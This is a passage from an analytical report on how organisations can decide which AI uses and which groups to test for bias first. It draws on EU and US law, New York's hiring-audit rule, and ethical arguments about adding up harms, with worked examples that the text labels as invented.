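The line between high-risk and other uses is sometimes hard to defend on grounds of fairness. The European Commission's examples for public services treat a tool that invites people to health screening as high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. A tool that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the public services entry. But being left off the list of people in need can do as much damage as being ruled ineligible. Barocas and colleagues cite a system for enrolling patients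 in a care programme that gave different risk scores to Black and white patients with comparable health, so the programme identified the two groups for enrolment at very different rates.

The fraud detector is an even clearer gap. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system used mainly to detect fraud is not high-risk under the entry on creditworthiness, and tools against money laundering usually aren't either. The fact that people need a bank account to live doesn't change this. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the broad idea of an essential service explains why the law covers the area, but only the listed uses count as high-risk.

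A provider can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk. It must document its reasons before release, and it can't make this argument if the system profiles people, according to the text of Article 6 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

For systems in this category, Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act comes close to requiring a bias test. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. But the article concerns data and does not require a disaggregated evaluation of the finished system, so a provider could balance its data carefully and still release a system that makes more mistakes about one group.

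Outside the high-risk category, the Omnibus lets organisations process sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". According to the same law, harmful bias can arise in these other systems too, such as tools that assess permit applications.

The amended Act also helps companies that build on another company's model. If a company turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the company takes over the provider's duties, and the supplier must disclose known limitations and give the company technical access for testing. A supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly ruling out such a change in advance.

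#### The United States

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets the federal category, defining AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, credit, health or access to government services. This single category replaced the previous administration's several risk levels (ML Strategies, 2025), but the underlying approach remained. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the minimum practices in both administrations' memoranda to a decade of work by civil society, industry and academics.

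Agencies had a year to adopt those practices or stop using the AI, so the deadline passed in April 2026. They must test a high-impact use before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it for harm, including possible violations of civil rights law. If an agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it must test by other means, such as sending queries and observing the results. Small pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum mentions discrimination as a risk and calls for information on what the data contain about legally protected classes, where applicable, but it doesn't tell agencies to compare results between groups. An agency could meet the testing requirement with an overall accuracy figure, but it would then be poorly equipped to notice a civil rights problem through monitoring.

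The memorandum binds agencies, not private companies. It classifies the use of AI to detect fraud against public services as high-impact by default, whereas the EU does not classify a bank's fraud detector as high-risk.

Colorado has moved away from bias testing. Its new law, signed on 14 May 2026, will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

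Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement removes that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the new law drops annual impact assessments but retains disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. These rights help individuals who suspect a mistake, but one person's appeal can't show that a tool rejects a whole group more often. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools.

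| | EU high-risk uses | US federal high-impact AI | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | April 2026 | January 2027, unless delayed |
| CV screener | Covered | Covered if an agency hires with it | Covered if it materially influences hiring |
| Fraud detector | Usually not covered | Covered if it protects government services | Depends on whether a freeze counts as a covered decision |
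| Meeting summariser | Only if its use changes | Only if its use changes | Only if its use changes |
| Must anyone test for bias? | Providers must examine data for bias | General testing and monitoring, with no set comparison of groups | No |

The legal categories work best as a minimum for choosing what to test. Any use they cover belongs in the organisation's top tier, because lawmakers have already judged that the stakes are high. Other uses still have to go through the screening questions.

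### Matching the test to the use

Once a team has decided which use to test next, it needs a test that fits that use. Bouchard offers a decision tree for products built on language models. The choice of test depends on whether the task is generating text, classifying things or recommending them, whether the prompts mention attributes such as gender or race, and what the people with a stake in the product think fairness requires.

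Under the decision tree, a team testing a meeting summariser would measure toxicity and stereotyping by the share of responses that a classifier flags. Because meetings contain words such as "he" and "she", the team should also swap those words and compare the two summaries. It would skip this test for uses where the answer should change with the swap, as is sometimes the case with medical advice.

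*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that automates much of this. A team using it supplies a sample of its own prompts and a connection to the model. The program generates several responses to each prompt, makes the swapped versions from word lists and calculates the measures.

For a CV screener that accepts or rejects people, the measure depends on what the team means by fairness. If the team wants equal shares of each group to pass, it compares selection rates. When 20% of men and 15% of women pass, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75. If the team wants equally suitable people to have equal chances, it compares error rates. This requires knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well, which employers rarely find out.

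Bouchard recommends checking false negatives for decisions that help people and false positives for decisions that punish them. This works only if the team defines "positive" carefully, because a wrongly rejected applicant is a false negative for a program that predicts who is suitable and a false positive for one that predicts who is unsuitable. It is safer to describe the harmful mistake in words before choosing which error to check.

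The fraud detector probably isn't a language model, but the tree's classification measures still apply because they come from older toolkits that work for any classifier. Freezing an account is a punishment, so the tree offers two measures of false positives, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. Suppose that groups A and B each have 10,000 honest customers. The detector freezes the accounts of 20 honest customers and 20 fraudsters in group A, and 50 of each in group B. Half of the frozen accounts in each group belong to honest people, so the false discovery rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 0.5% in group B and 0.2% in group A, so an honest customer in group B is two and a half times as likely to lose access to their money. For a team worried about honest customers, the false positive rate is the better measure to compare.

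The framework has gaps that affect all three systems. Swapping words works for gender, but no simple word list covers age or disability, and a CV can reveal its owner's sex through a school or a sport without using a pronoun. The classifiers are also biased, and Bouchard warns that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that mentions minority groups. The similarity scores are hard to interpret too. After a gender swap, conversation summaries scored about 0.9 out of 1, against 0.51 to 0.57 for open-ended prompts such as "The woman should work as". Bouchard takes the low scores as evidence that the models treat men and women differently, but two answers to the same open-ended prompt would also differ, and the results don't include that comparison.

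The most serious gap for the summariser is that none of the measures for generated text tests whether the product works equally well for everyone. A summary that leaves out half of what a speaker with a strong accent said can still be polite and free of stereotypes. The team would need to add its own test, for example by having people with different accents say the same things in a meeting and counting how many of their points appear in the summary.

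### Small harms in the bottom tier

A fair objection to tiers is that sorting systems by their effect on single decisions overlooks harm that builds up. Suppose 2% of the summariser's five million users have an accent it handles badly, and each spends five minutes a week correcting it. Together, those 100,000 people would spend more than 8,000 hours a week correcting a product that the screening questions placed in the lowest tier.

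Prioritising products one by one hides the fact that the same people may face the problem in several of them. If a dictation tool, a phone menu and a meeting summariser all mishear someone, each team sees a minor nuisance, but that person deals with errors throughout the working day. This is more likely when the products share a model, because one weakness can appear in all of them at once.

Defenders of tiers can reply that a low tier only means a later or cheaper test. A single test of the model or speech recogniser can also find a shared weakness, so harm may be cheapest to reduce in the bottom tier. A team can move a use to a higher tier when people meet it every day, when complaints accumulate or when other products fail the same group.

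The strength of this reply depends on whether teams run the quick tests. A team with as little time for fairness as the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed could easily skip them for systems in the bottom tier. The EU's rules wouldn't prevent this, because they permit bias checks outside the high-risk category but don't require them. Tiers also don't settle how many lost minutes are as bad as one wrongly frozen account, a question of values that anyone ranking systems by harm has to face.

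An organisation can check whether its screening questions work by testing a random sample of bottom-tier uses each year as if they were in the middle tier. In the invented example, testing five of the 20 bottom-tier uses would add five weeks to the 42. If four of the 20 were in the wrong tier, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 72% of the time.

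## Ranking by severity of harm and number of people

Tiers can leave a team with several serious uses and no order among them. Many teams then reach for a rule that multiplies three estimates:

priority = chance of a disparity × extra harm per person × number of people

Ranking by severity of harm and number of people is ordinary risk management applied to fairness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. The applied scientist who told Madaio and colleagues about multiplying harm by share of users proposed the same rule, but without weighting by likelihood.

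### Estimating the terms before a test

The chance of a disparity is the probability, estimated before any testing, that the system serves the group badly enough to cause the harm. Results for similar systems are the best guide. After Gender Shades, for instance, a team with an untested face classifier had good reason to estimate a high chance for darker-skinned women. Without such results, the team can ask several informed people for separate estimates and compare their reasons. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues point out that the resulting figures are beliefs. Nobody has checked them against how often the harms occur.

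The extra harm per person is the severity of the harm someone suffers because the system works less well for them than for everyone else. Severity includes how hard the harm is to undo. To compare harms, the team needs a common unit, such as an hour of lost time. It could ask people whose accounts have been frozen how many hours of tedious corrections they would have accepted to avoid the freeze. People can also help list the harms. Participants in *ECHO* (2025), for example, matched kinds of bias with the harms they might cause patients and job applicants.

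The number of people is the number harmed, which is usually smaller than the group. In the earlier fraud example, the detector froze the accounts of 50 of group B's 10,000 honest customers. At group A's rate it would have frozen 20, so the disparity harmed 30 people. A team could instead enter all 10,000 customers with an average severity of 0.003 of a freeze each. Severity times number of people would be the same, but the average makes a serious harm look trivial, which matters for any rule that considers severity on its own.

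Scores out of five don't work in this formula because the highest score is only five times the lowest. If the harms are equally likely, a group more than five times as large as another always ranks first, however severe the harm to the smaller group. A small difference in score can also stand for a very large difference in harm. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm extends to a million deaths.

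### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose, with invented figures, that a text predictor may serve speakers of a regional dialect badly, costing two million of them an hour a year each. Call that hour one unit of harm. A fraud detector may wrongly freeze the accounts of 20,000 recent migrants, and each freeze is as bad as 60 lost hours. The team thinks that the two disparities are equally likely, so the chances cancel out:

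- Dialect speakers: 2,000,000 × 1 = 2.0 million
- Recent migrants: 20,000 × 60 = 1.2 million

By this formula, the team should test the text predictor first. A team that put severity first would start with the migrants, because their harm has a severity score of 60, compared with 1 for the text predictor. A team that gave double weight to harm to a disadvantaged group would also start with the migrants, because their total would rise to 2.4 million.

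The formula's ranking is sensitive to its inputs here. The migrants would come first if their disparity were more than 1.67 times as likely as the other disparity, or if a freeze were as bad as 101 lost hours instead of 60. Few teams can estimate likelihood or severity that precisely.

Madaio and colleagues warn that such calculations can become majoritarian by favouring large groups. A badly served group that makes up 1% of a system's users must suffer 20 times as much extra harm per person to score as high as one that makes up 20%. The best-served group scores zero because it suffers no extra harm. Splitting a group into smaller ones also lowers the score of each part. If the team splits the migrants evenly into men and women, each half scores 0.6 million, although nobody's situation has changed.

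### The argument for adding up harms

The formula rests on five premises:

1. A harm of a given size matters equally, whoever suffers it.
2. A single scale can measure different harms, so a team can call one harm 60 times as bad as another.
3. Harms add up across people without limit, so a harm to a thousand people matters a thousand times as much as the same harm to one.
4. An uncertain harm counts in proportion to its chance.
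5. A team should first test where the total is greatest.

There is a good case for adding up harms across people. If two people matter equally, it is hard to explain why the second frozen account should count for less than the first. A rule that ignored numbers would rank a disparity that hurts 20 migrants the same as one that hurts 20,000. The final premise is weaker, because it leaves out the value of running the test, which is low if the team already knows enough to act. The main ethical objections, however, concern whether equal harms always matter equally and whether small harms can add up without limit.

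### Priority to people who are worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a family with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city with special treatment for the second child or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Parfit illustrates how well off each child would be with these figures:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum |
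|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Anyone who only adds up benefits must choose the suburb. Many people still lean towards the city, and Parfit's Priority View explains why: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." To favour the city on this view, the family would have to count one unit of benefit to the disabled child as worth more than five units to the healthy child.

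The Priority View doesn't specify how large the extra weight should be. Parfit accepts that people must use their judgement, and that a large enough benefit to the better off can still outweigh a smaller benefit to the worse off. In the worked case, a weight of 1.5 gives the migrants 1.8 million and ranks them second, while a weight of 2 ranks them first. The argument supports some extra weight, but it gives a team no principle for choosing 2 over 1.5.

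A ranking that gives extra weight to people who are worse off must also avoid counting the same disadvantage twice. A frozen account does more damage to someone with no savings, and the estimate of harm per person should include that difference. The extra weight is then applied to that estimate, and reflects the view that an equal harm matters more when it falls on someone worse off.

"Worse off" is ambiguous. Parfit distinguishes being worse off over a whole life from being worse off now, and imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. A wealthy customer whose account is frozen on the day the rent is due may be worse off at that moment than a poor person whose text predictor works badly, though not over their whole lives.

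An organisation usually knows less about individuals than about groups, so it would probably apply the weight to a whole group, including members who are doing well. People also disagree about which groups deserve it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), liberals were more likely than conservatives to regard several groups as marginalised. When asked about bail decisions, members of racial minorities were more likely to name racial groups.

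### Small claims against large ones

Small harms to enough people can still outrank a larger harm that is given extra weight. Even with the migrants' harm counted double, the dialect speakers would come first again if there were more than 2.4 million of them.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that some claims are too small to count at all against a much larger one. For example, if a health service can either save one young adult's life or spare other people a mild headache for a day, he holds that no number of headaches outweighs the life, although saving enough people from paraplegia can. Under any rule that simply adds up claims, enough headaches would also outweigh the life.

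Voorhoeve had already named this principle "Aggregate Relevant Claims" in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). The later paper offers a test of which claims are relevant. A weaker claim is relevant if, in the place of the person who has it and caring about your own interests as much as morality allows, you could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. For example, you may use your own resources to save yourself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache. The relevant claims are then added together, with stronger claims counting for more.

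Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% thought no number of cases of either ailment could outweigh the life, and 4.1% thought enough cases of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people already interested in the question were over-represented.

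It would probably be wrong to save yourself an hour of retyping over a year rather than spare a stranger a frozen account and a missed rent payment. If so, the dialect speakers' claims are irrelevant in the worked case, and would be even if there were 20 million speakers. The principle restricts adding harms across people, but a team can still add up the harms to one person. Someone who loses 20 minutes every working day because several products share the same weakness loses more than 80 hours a year, and so has a substantial claim.

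One objection to the principle is that adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one. A million people face a harm of 6 units and 20,000 face a harm of 60, so all the claims count and the million come first, by 6.0 million to 1.2 million. Then the organisation buys a system that may do 600 units of harm to 100 people. The 6-unit claims now fall below the cutoff and the 20,000 come first, although nothing about either group has changed. Voorhoeve defends the principle against this objection, but an organisation that keeps acquiring systems would have to keep reordering its list. It could avoid some of this by fixing the cutoff for a year at a time. Tiers have a similar effect, since they stop small harms in the bottom tier from outweighing serious ones in the top tier.

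Voorhoeve considers only harms with natural causes and known outcomes, whereas testers have to work with probabilities. Suppose each of five million people has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongfully arrested because of a face-recognition search. If testers discount each claim by its probability before deciding whether it counts, every claim will seem as minor as a headache, and they will leave about five expected arrests out of the ranking. It would be safer to decide whether a claim counts based on the full harm, and discount for probability afterwards.

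### The United Nations' rule

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011 as a standard for all companies, though they are not legally binding. Under these principles, a company that cannot address all its harmful effects on human rights at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible.

The United Nations' guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines the severity of an impact as its gravity (scale), the number of people affected (scope), and any limit on restoring them to a position at least as good as before (irremediability). Money counts as a remedy only if it can restore them to that position. Refunding a bank charge, for example, doesn't give someone back a lost tenancy.

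Severity also depends on scope, the number of people affected. An impact can count as severe on any one of the three grounds, so two million dialect speakers could qualify by number and 20,000 migrants by gravity. The guide gives no way to weigh one against the other. The migrants would probably still come first, because the principles concern harms that reduce people's ability to enjoy their human rights. The dialect speakers' hour of retyping hardly does that, unless it is part of something larger, such as discrimination at work. This threshold would exclude many of the same small claims as Voorhoeve's test.

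The UN guide departs further from the formula in how it treats probability. Suppose the fraud disparity has a 5% chance of existing and the dialect disparity has a 50% chance. The expected harms are then 60,000 and 1.0 million units, so the formula ranks the dialect speakers far ahead. Under the UN guide, low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe potential impact lower priority. That makes sense for precautions, but testers can't follow it strictly because they can imagine a severe harm from almost any system. The guide also allows probability to influence the order in some circumstances. A workable compromise is to choose a shortlist by severity and then use probability to order it.

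The principles also require a company to deal with every impact, starting with the worst. A team that uses only the formula may never reach a small group if new systems with millions of users keep ranking above it.

### Who decides how bad a harm is

All of these rules depend on somebody's judgement of severity, and product teams mostly use their own. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared AI practitioners' priorities with other people's. The survey covered 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online jobs such as labelling data) and 175 practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in settings such as loan decisions and film recommendations, and chose between values that conflicted.

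In the representative sample, 76% chose safety as one of their five values. Practitioners chose safety less often and fairness more often, but in the specific settings they rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. Practitioners therefore seem to care more about fairness than the public when respondents rank values, but less when they rate them.

When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly over which to put first. Liberal respondents were more likely than others to choose fairness, but respondents who reported experience of discrimination were not. Politics also explained about 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public in how they valued fairness, since 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's, so surveying them is a cheap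 way to gauge public opinion, but it does not replace consulting the people a system harms. The survey covered broad values, so it does not measure how severe people consider a particular harm, such as a frozen account. It was also limited to the United States, and most of its practitioners were recruited through Twitter.

More recent studies ask people to rate harms directly. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had four raters with experience of disability rate the harmfulness of 175 language-model prompts from 1 to 5. The raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but all four ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99, where 1 means identical orders). Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-scoring categories matched their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with such a high correlation unless the differences were small.

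If a team used these scores as units of harm, replacing one rater with another could double a group's total, more than enough to reverse the result of the worked case. The order of severity would hardly change, though. Severity also can't stand in for the chance of a failure, because in the same study, how harmful a prompt seemed explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the models gave a harmful answer.

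Raters in different countries may rank the severity of harms differently. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments, most of them hostile or demeaning towards disabled people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Indian raters gave those comments an average toxicity of 7.13 and the Americans 6.55. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was only about 0.5. Part of the contrast with DisaBench is statistical, because each comment had only three to five ratings, and averages over whole categories are less noisy. Language models were poor substitutes for either group. The four American models tended to overestimate the harm and the four Indian ones to underestimate it.

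Agreement among staff is weak evidence that they have judged a harm correctly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Demographic groups differed less when guessing others' views than when giving their own. A team guessing how harmful other people would find something may therefore agree only because its members share assumptions.

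Averaging severity ratings can also favor the majority. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote among raters can erase minority views, including those of the people most exposed to a harm. A team can help avoid this by keeping each group's ratings separate. It should also ask every group to rate all the harms, because people who rate only the harms that affect them have nothing to compare those harms with.

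### Which rankings survive a change of rule

*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks categories of harm using only an order of severity, without numerical values, then repeats the ranking with other orders to see what changes. A team can test its own priorities the same way by changing the rule. The table adds two more invented cases to those of the dialect speakers and the migrants, again with equal chances. The double weight applies to disabled claimants and recent migrants.

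| System and group | People | Harm each | Total harm | Place by total | Place with double weight | Place by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits checker, disabled claimants | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text predictor, dialect speakers | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2.0 million | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fraud detector, recent migrants | 20,000 | 60 | 1.2 million | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Meeting summariser, people with certain accents | 100,000 | 4 | 0.4 million | 4 | 4 | 3 |

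The benefits checker comes first under every rule, and the fraud detector always ranks above the meeting summariser. In both comparisons, the harm that is worse for each person is also larger in total. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change such a ranking, provided that the people facing the worse harm are at least as badly off as the others. Applying Voorhoeve's limit on small claims doesn't change it either. The UN's rule would almost certainly give the same ranking.

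The ranking by total harm can still change if some disparities are more likely than others. The benefits checker would drop from first place if its disparity were less than two-thirds as likely as the text predictor's.

The text predictor's rank varies between second and last because only the number of people it affects favours testing it early. More accurate estimates would not settle its rank unless they changed the order of the totals or of the harms. Someone has to decide how many lost hours, if any, outweigh a frozen account, and should record the answer before seeing which system it favours. Until then, the team can start with the benefits checker, whose rank doesn't depend on the answer.

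## What makes a group relevant

The worked case started from a list of groups that somebody had already thought of. The list included recent migrants and dialect speakers but left out most other groups. A team needs reasons for choosing which groups to list before it can rank them.

A group may be worth including for three main reasons. The law may protect it, its members may be disadvantaged where people use the system, or there may be a technical reason to expect the system to fail for them. For example, a speech recogniser may have learned from recordings that contain hardly any Nigerian accents.

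Each ground affects the ranking differently. A technical reason raises the estimated chance of a disparity. Disadvantage raises the harm per person, or the weight a team gives to that harm. Legal protection changes neither estimate, but it means the organisation may have to defend the results in court.

For a face classifier in the United States, darker-skinned women qualify on all three grounds. Many groups qualify on only one or two:

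| Group and system | Does the law name it? | Disadvantaged there? | Technical reason to expect failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, face classifier in the US | Yes, by colour and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Speakers of British English, text predictor in the US | No | Usually not | A weak one |
| People who wear glasses, face scanner | No | No | Yes |
| Dalits (the castes once called "untouchable"), CV screener in India | Yes | Yes | Yes, if names reveal caste |
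| People who apply at night, loan program | No | Perhaps | None until the results are in |

### Four hard cases

Madaio and colleagues thought there was a weak case for testing speakers of British English early, and for a text predictor in an American office that seems right. A model trained mostly on American text may make some errors on British English, but it still handles most British sentences well. The case is stronger for some other uses. If a university marked entrance essays with a program that treats "colour" as a spelling mistake, British applicants would lose marks that Americans competing for the same places would keep. "British English" is also a broad group. A speech recogniser may transcribe a newsreader perfectly and fail on a bus driver from Glasgow, so the speakers with the strongest case for early testing may be a small part of the group the team first named.

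People who wear glasses are the clearest example of a group that is relevant for purely technical reasons. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally doesn't count poor eyesight as a disability if ordinary glasses correct it, and few people would call the wearers marginalised. But Barocas and colleagues list glasses among the things known to affect face-based systems, and say that they may be of interest in their own right. An employee whose face the office door scanner fails to recognise every morning because of glare on their lenses has a reasonable complaint, whatever group they belong to. The test is also easy to run, since the same people can walk up to the scanner with and without their glasses. It may also help explain differences between age groups, because older people wear glasses more often and errors caused by glasses can seem to be caused by age.

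Which groups are relevant depends heavily on place, as caste shows. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste, while American federal employment law does not mention it. A checklist based on that American law will leave out caste, even when it is used for a test in India, where a surname can reveal caste to recruiters and language models. Caste can also matter outside India. Seattle added it to the city's anti-discrimination law in 2023, and an American employer with many applicants of Indian descent has some reason to test for it even where no law requires it.

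The last row of the table concerns a group that exists only because of an algorithm. Suppose a lender's program rejects 30% of reliable borrowers who apply between midnight and five in the morning, but only 10% of reliable borrowers who apply at other times. No law protects night-time applicants, and hardly anyone would describe themselves as one. Many may be shift workers, such as nurses or cleaners, who are already badly paid. But even if they had nothing else in common, the program would still reject reliable borrowers in this group three times as often as other reliable borrowers.

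How much an odd lending rule harms the applicants it rejects depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere. If only one lender uses the rule, it is a nuisance, but if every lender buys the same program, those applicants can't borrow at all. None of the three grounds would have put them on a list of groups to test, because nobody had a reason to suspect the problem. A team can find such groups only by searching its results for them.

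### Which groups the law names

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws add disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age.

The law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Most performance disparities are unintended, so disparate impact law gives employers the strongest legal reason to look for them.

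The federal government has now turned against disparate impact. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been applying the theory unconstitutionally. According to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), statistical gaps should count only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". The opinion follows a 2025 executive order that had already led both the department and the EEOC to drop the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports.

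AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* stresses that the Justice Department's opinion changes neither Title VII nor existing precedent, so a rejected applicant can still sue over disparate impact unless the courts decide otherwise. Lawyers disagree about which agencies have to follow the opinion. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, whereas Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it.

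An American employer therefore faces less risk from federal agencies than it did two years ago, but about the same risk from private lawsuits. Some employers may wonder whether testing by race has itself become legally risky. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden raising or lowering applicants' scores because of their race, but a disaggregated evaluation only measures results for each group.

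The European Union has a longer list. Article 21 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The words "such as" mean that other grounds can also count. But the Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law.

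The directives that cover private employers have a shorter, closed list: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused to add obesity, although obesity can count as a disability if it limits someone's working life. EU directives protect fewer groups outside work. Those on access to goods and services cover race and sex but not age, so a lender whose program serves older customers badly may break only national law. Language appears in the Charter but not in the directives, so a worker whose accented speech a program misinterprets would usually have to show a link to ethnic origin.

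### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that tell companies exactly which groups to compare. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor before they can use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to compare men with women, compare seven categories of race and ethnicity, and compare the combinations of the two. The categories come from a form employers already use to report workforce data to the EEOC.

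For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the overall median. Employers must publish the ratios, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's own illustration, in which a tool screens the CVs of 2,571 applicants, shows what this can hide. These are four of its 14 combined categories:

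| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.789 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Only one of the 14 categories falls below that line, and the auditor may omit it. The reason for the exemption is that small numbers make such ratios unstable. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this category, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule that allows omissions also limits the damage, because it requires the auditor to justify each one and publish the category's size and selection rate. A careful reader can then work out the missing ratio.

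Groups defined by age, disability, religion or caste aren't on the list and get no such protection. The audit would count both a Dalit and a Brahmin as Asian. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) discusses "demographic inclusiveness" in assessing the law's limits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino run an auditing firm, so they have experience with current audits and an interest in broader ones.

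The required audits also leave out accent. Under the rule, tools that only translate or transcribe do not produce the kind of output that needs an audit. A program that garbles a Nigerian applicant's recorded interview can therefore fall outside the law altogether, even if the recruiter reads only the transcript. If a second program scores the transcript, that program may need an audit, but only by sex and race.

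The law requires employers to publish their ratios but doesn't require any particular ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The rule doesn't stop the employer from using that tool, though other discrimination laws might.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that accessibility and usability problems limited the benefit for ordinary job seekers.

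In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. It also reports that DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results.

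DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the agency has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, though hiring tools are only a small part of its work.

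### Is the legal list enough?

Many organisations would be content to test only the groups that the law names. They could argue that legislators have already identified the people who most need protection, that the list covers everyone the system affects, and that any serious failure outside it will also show up in a listed group. They could add that a company that added other groups would only be guessing or taking sides in politics.

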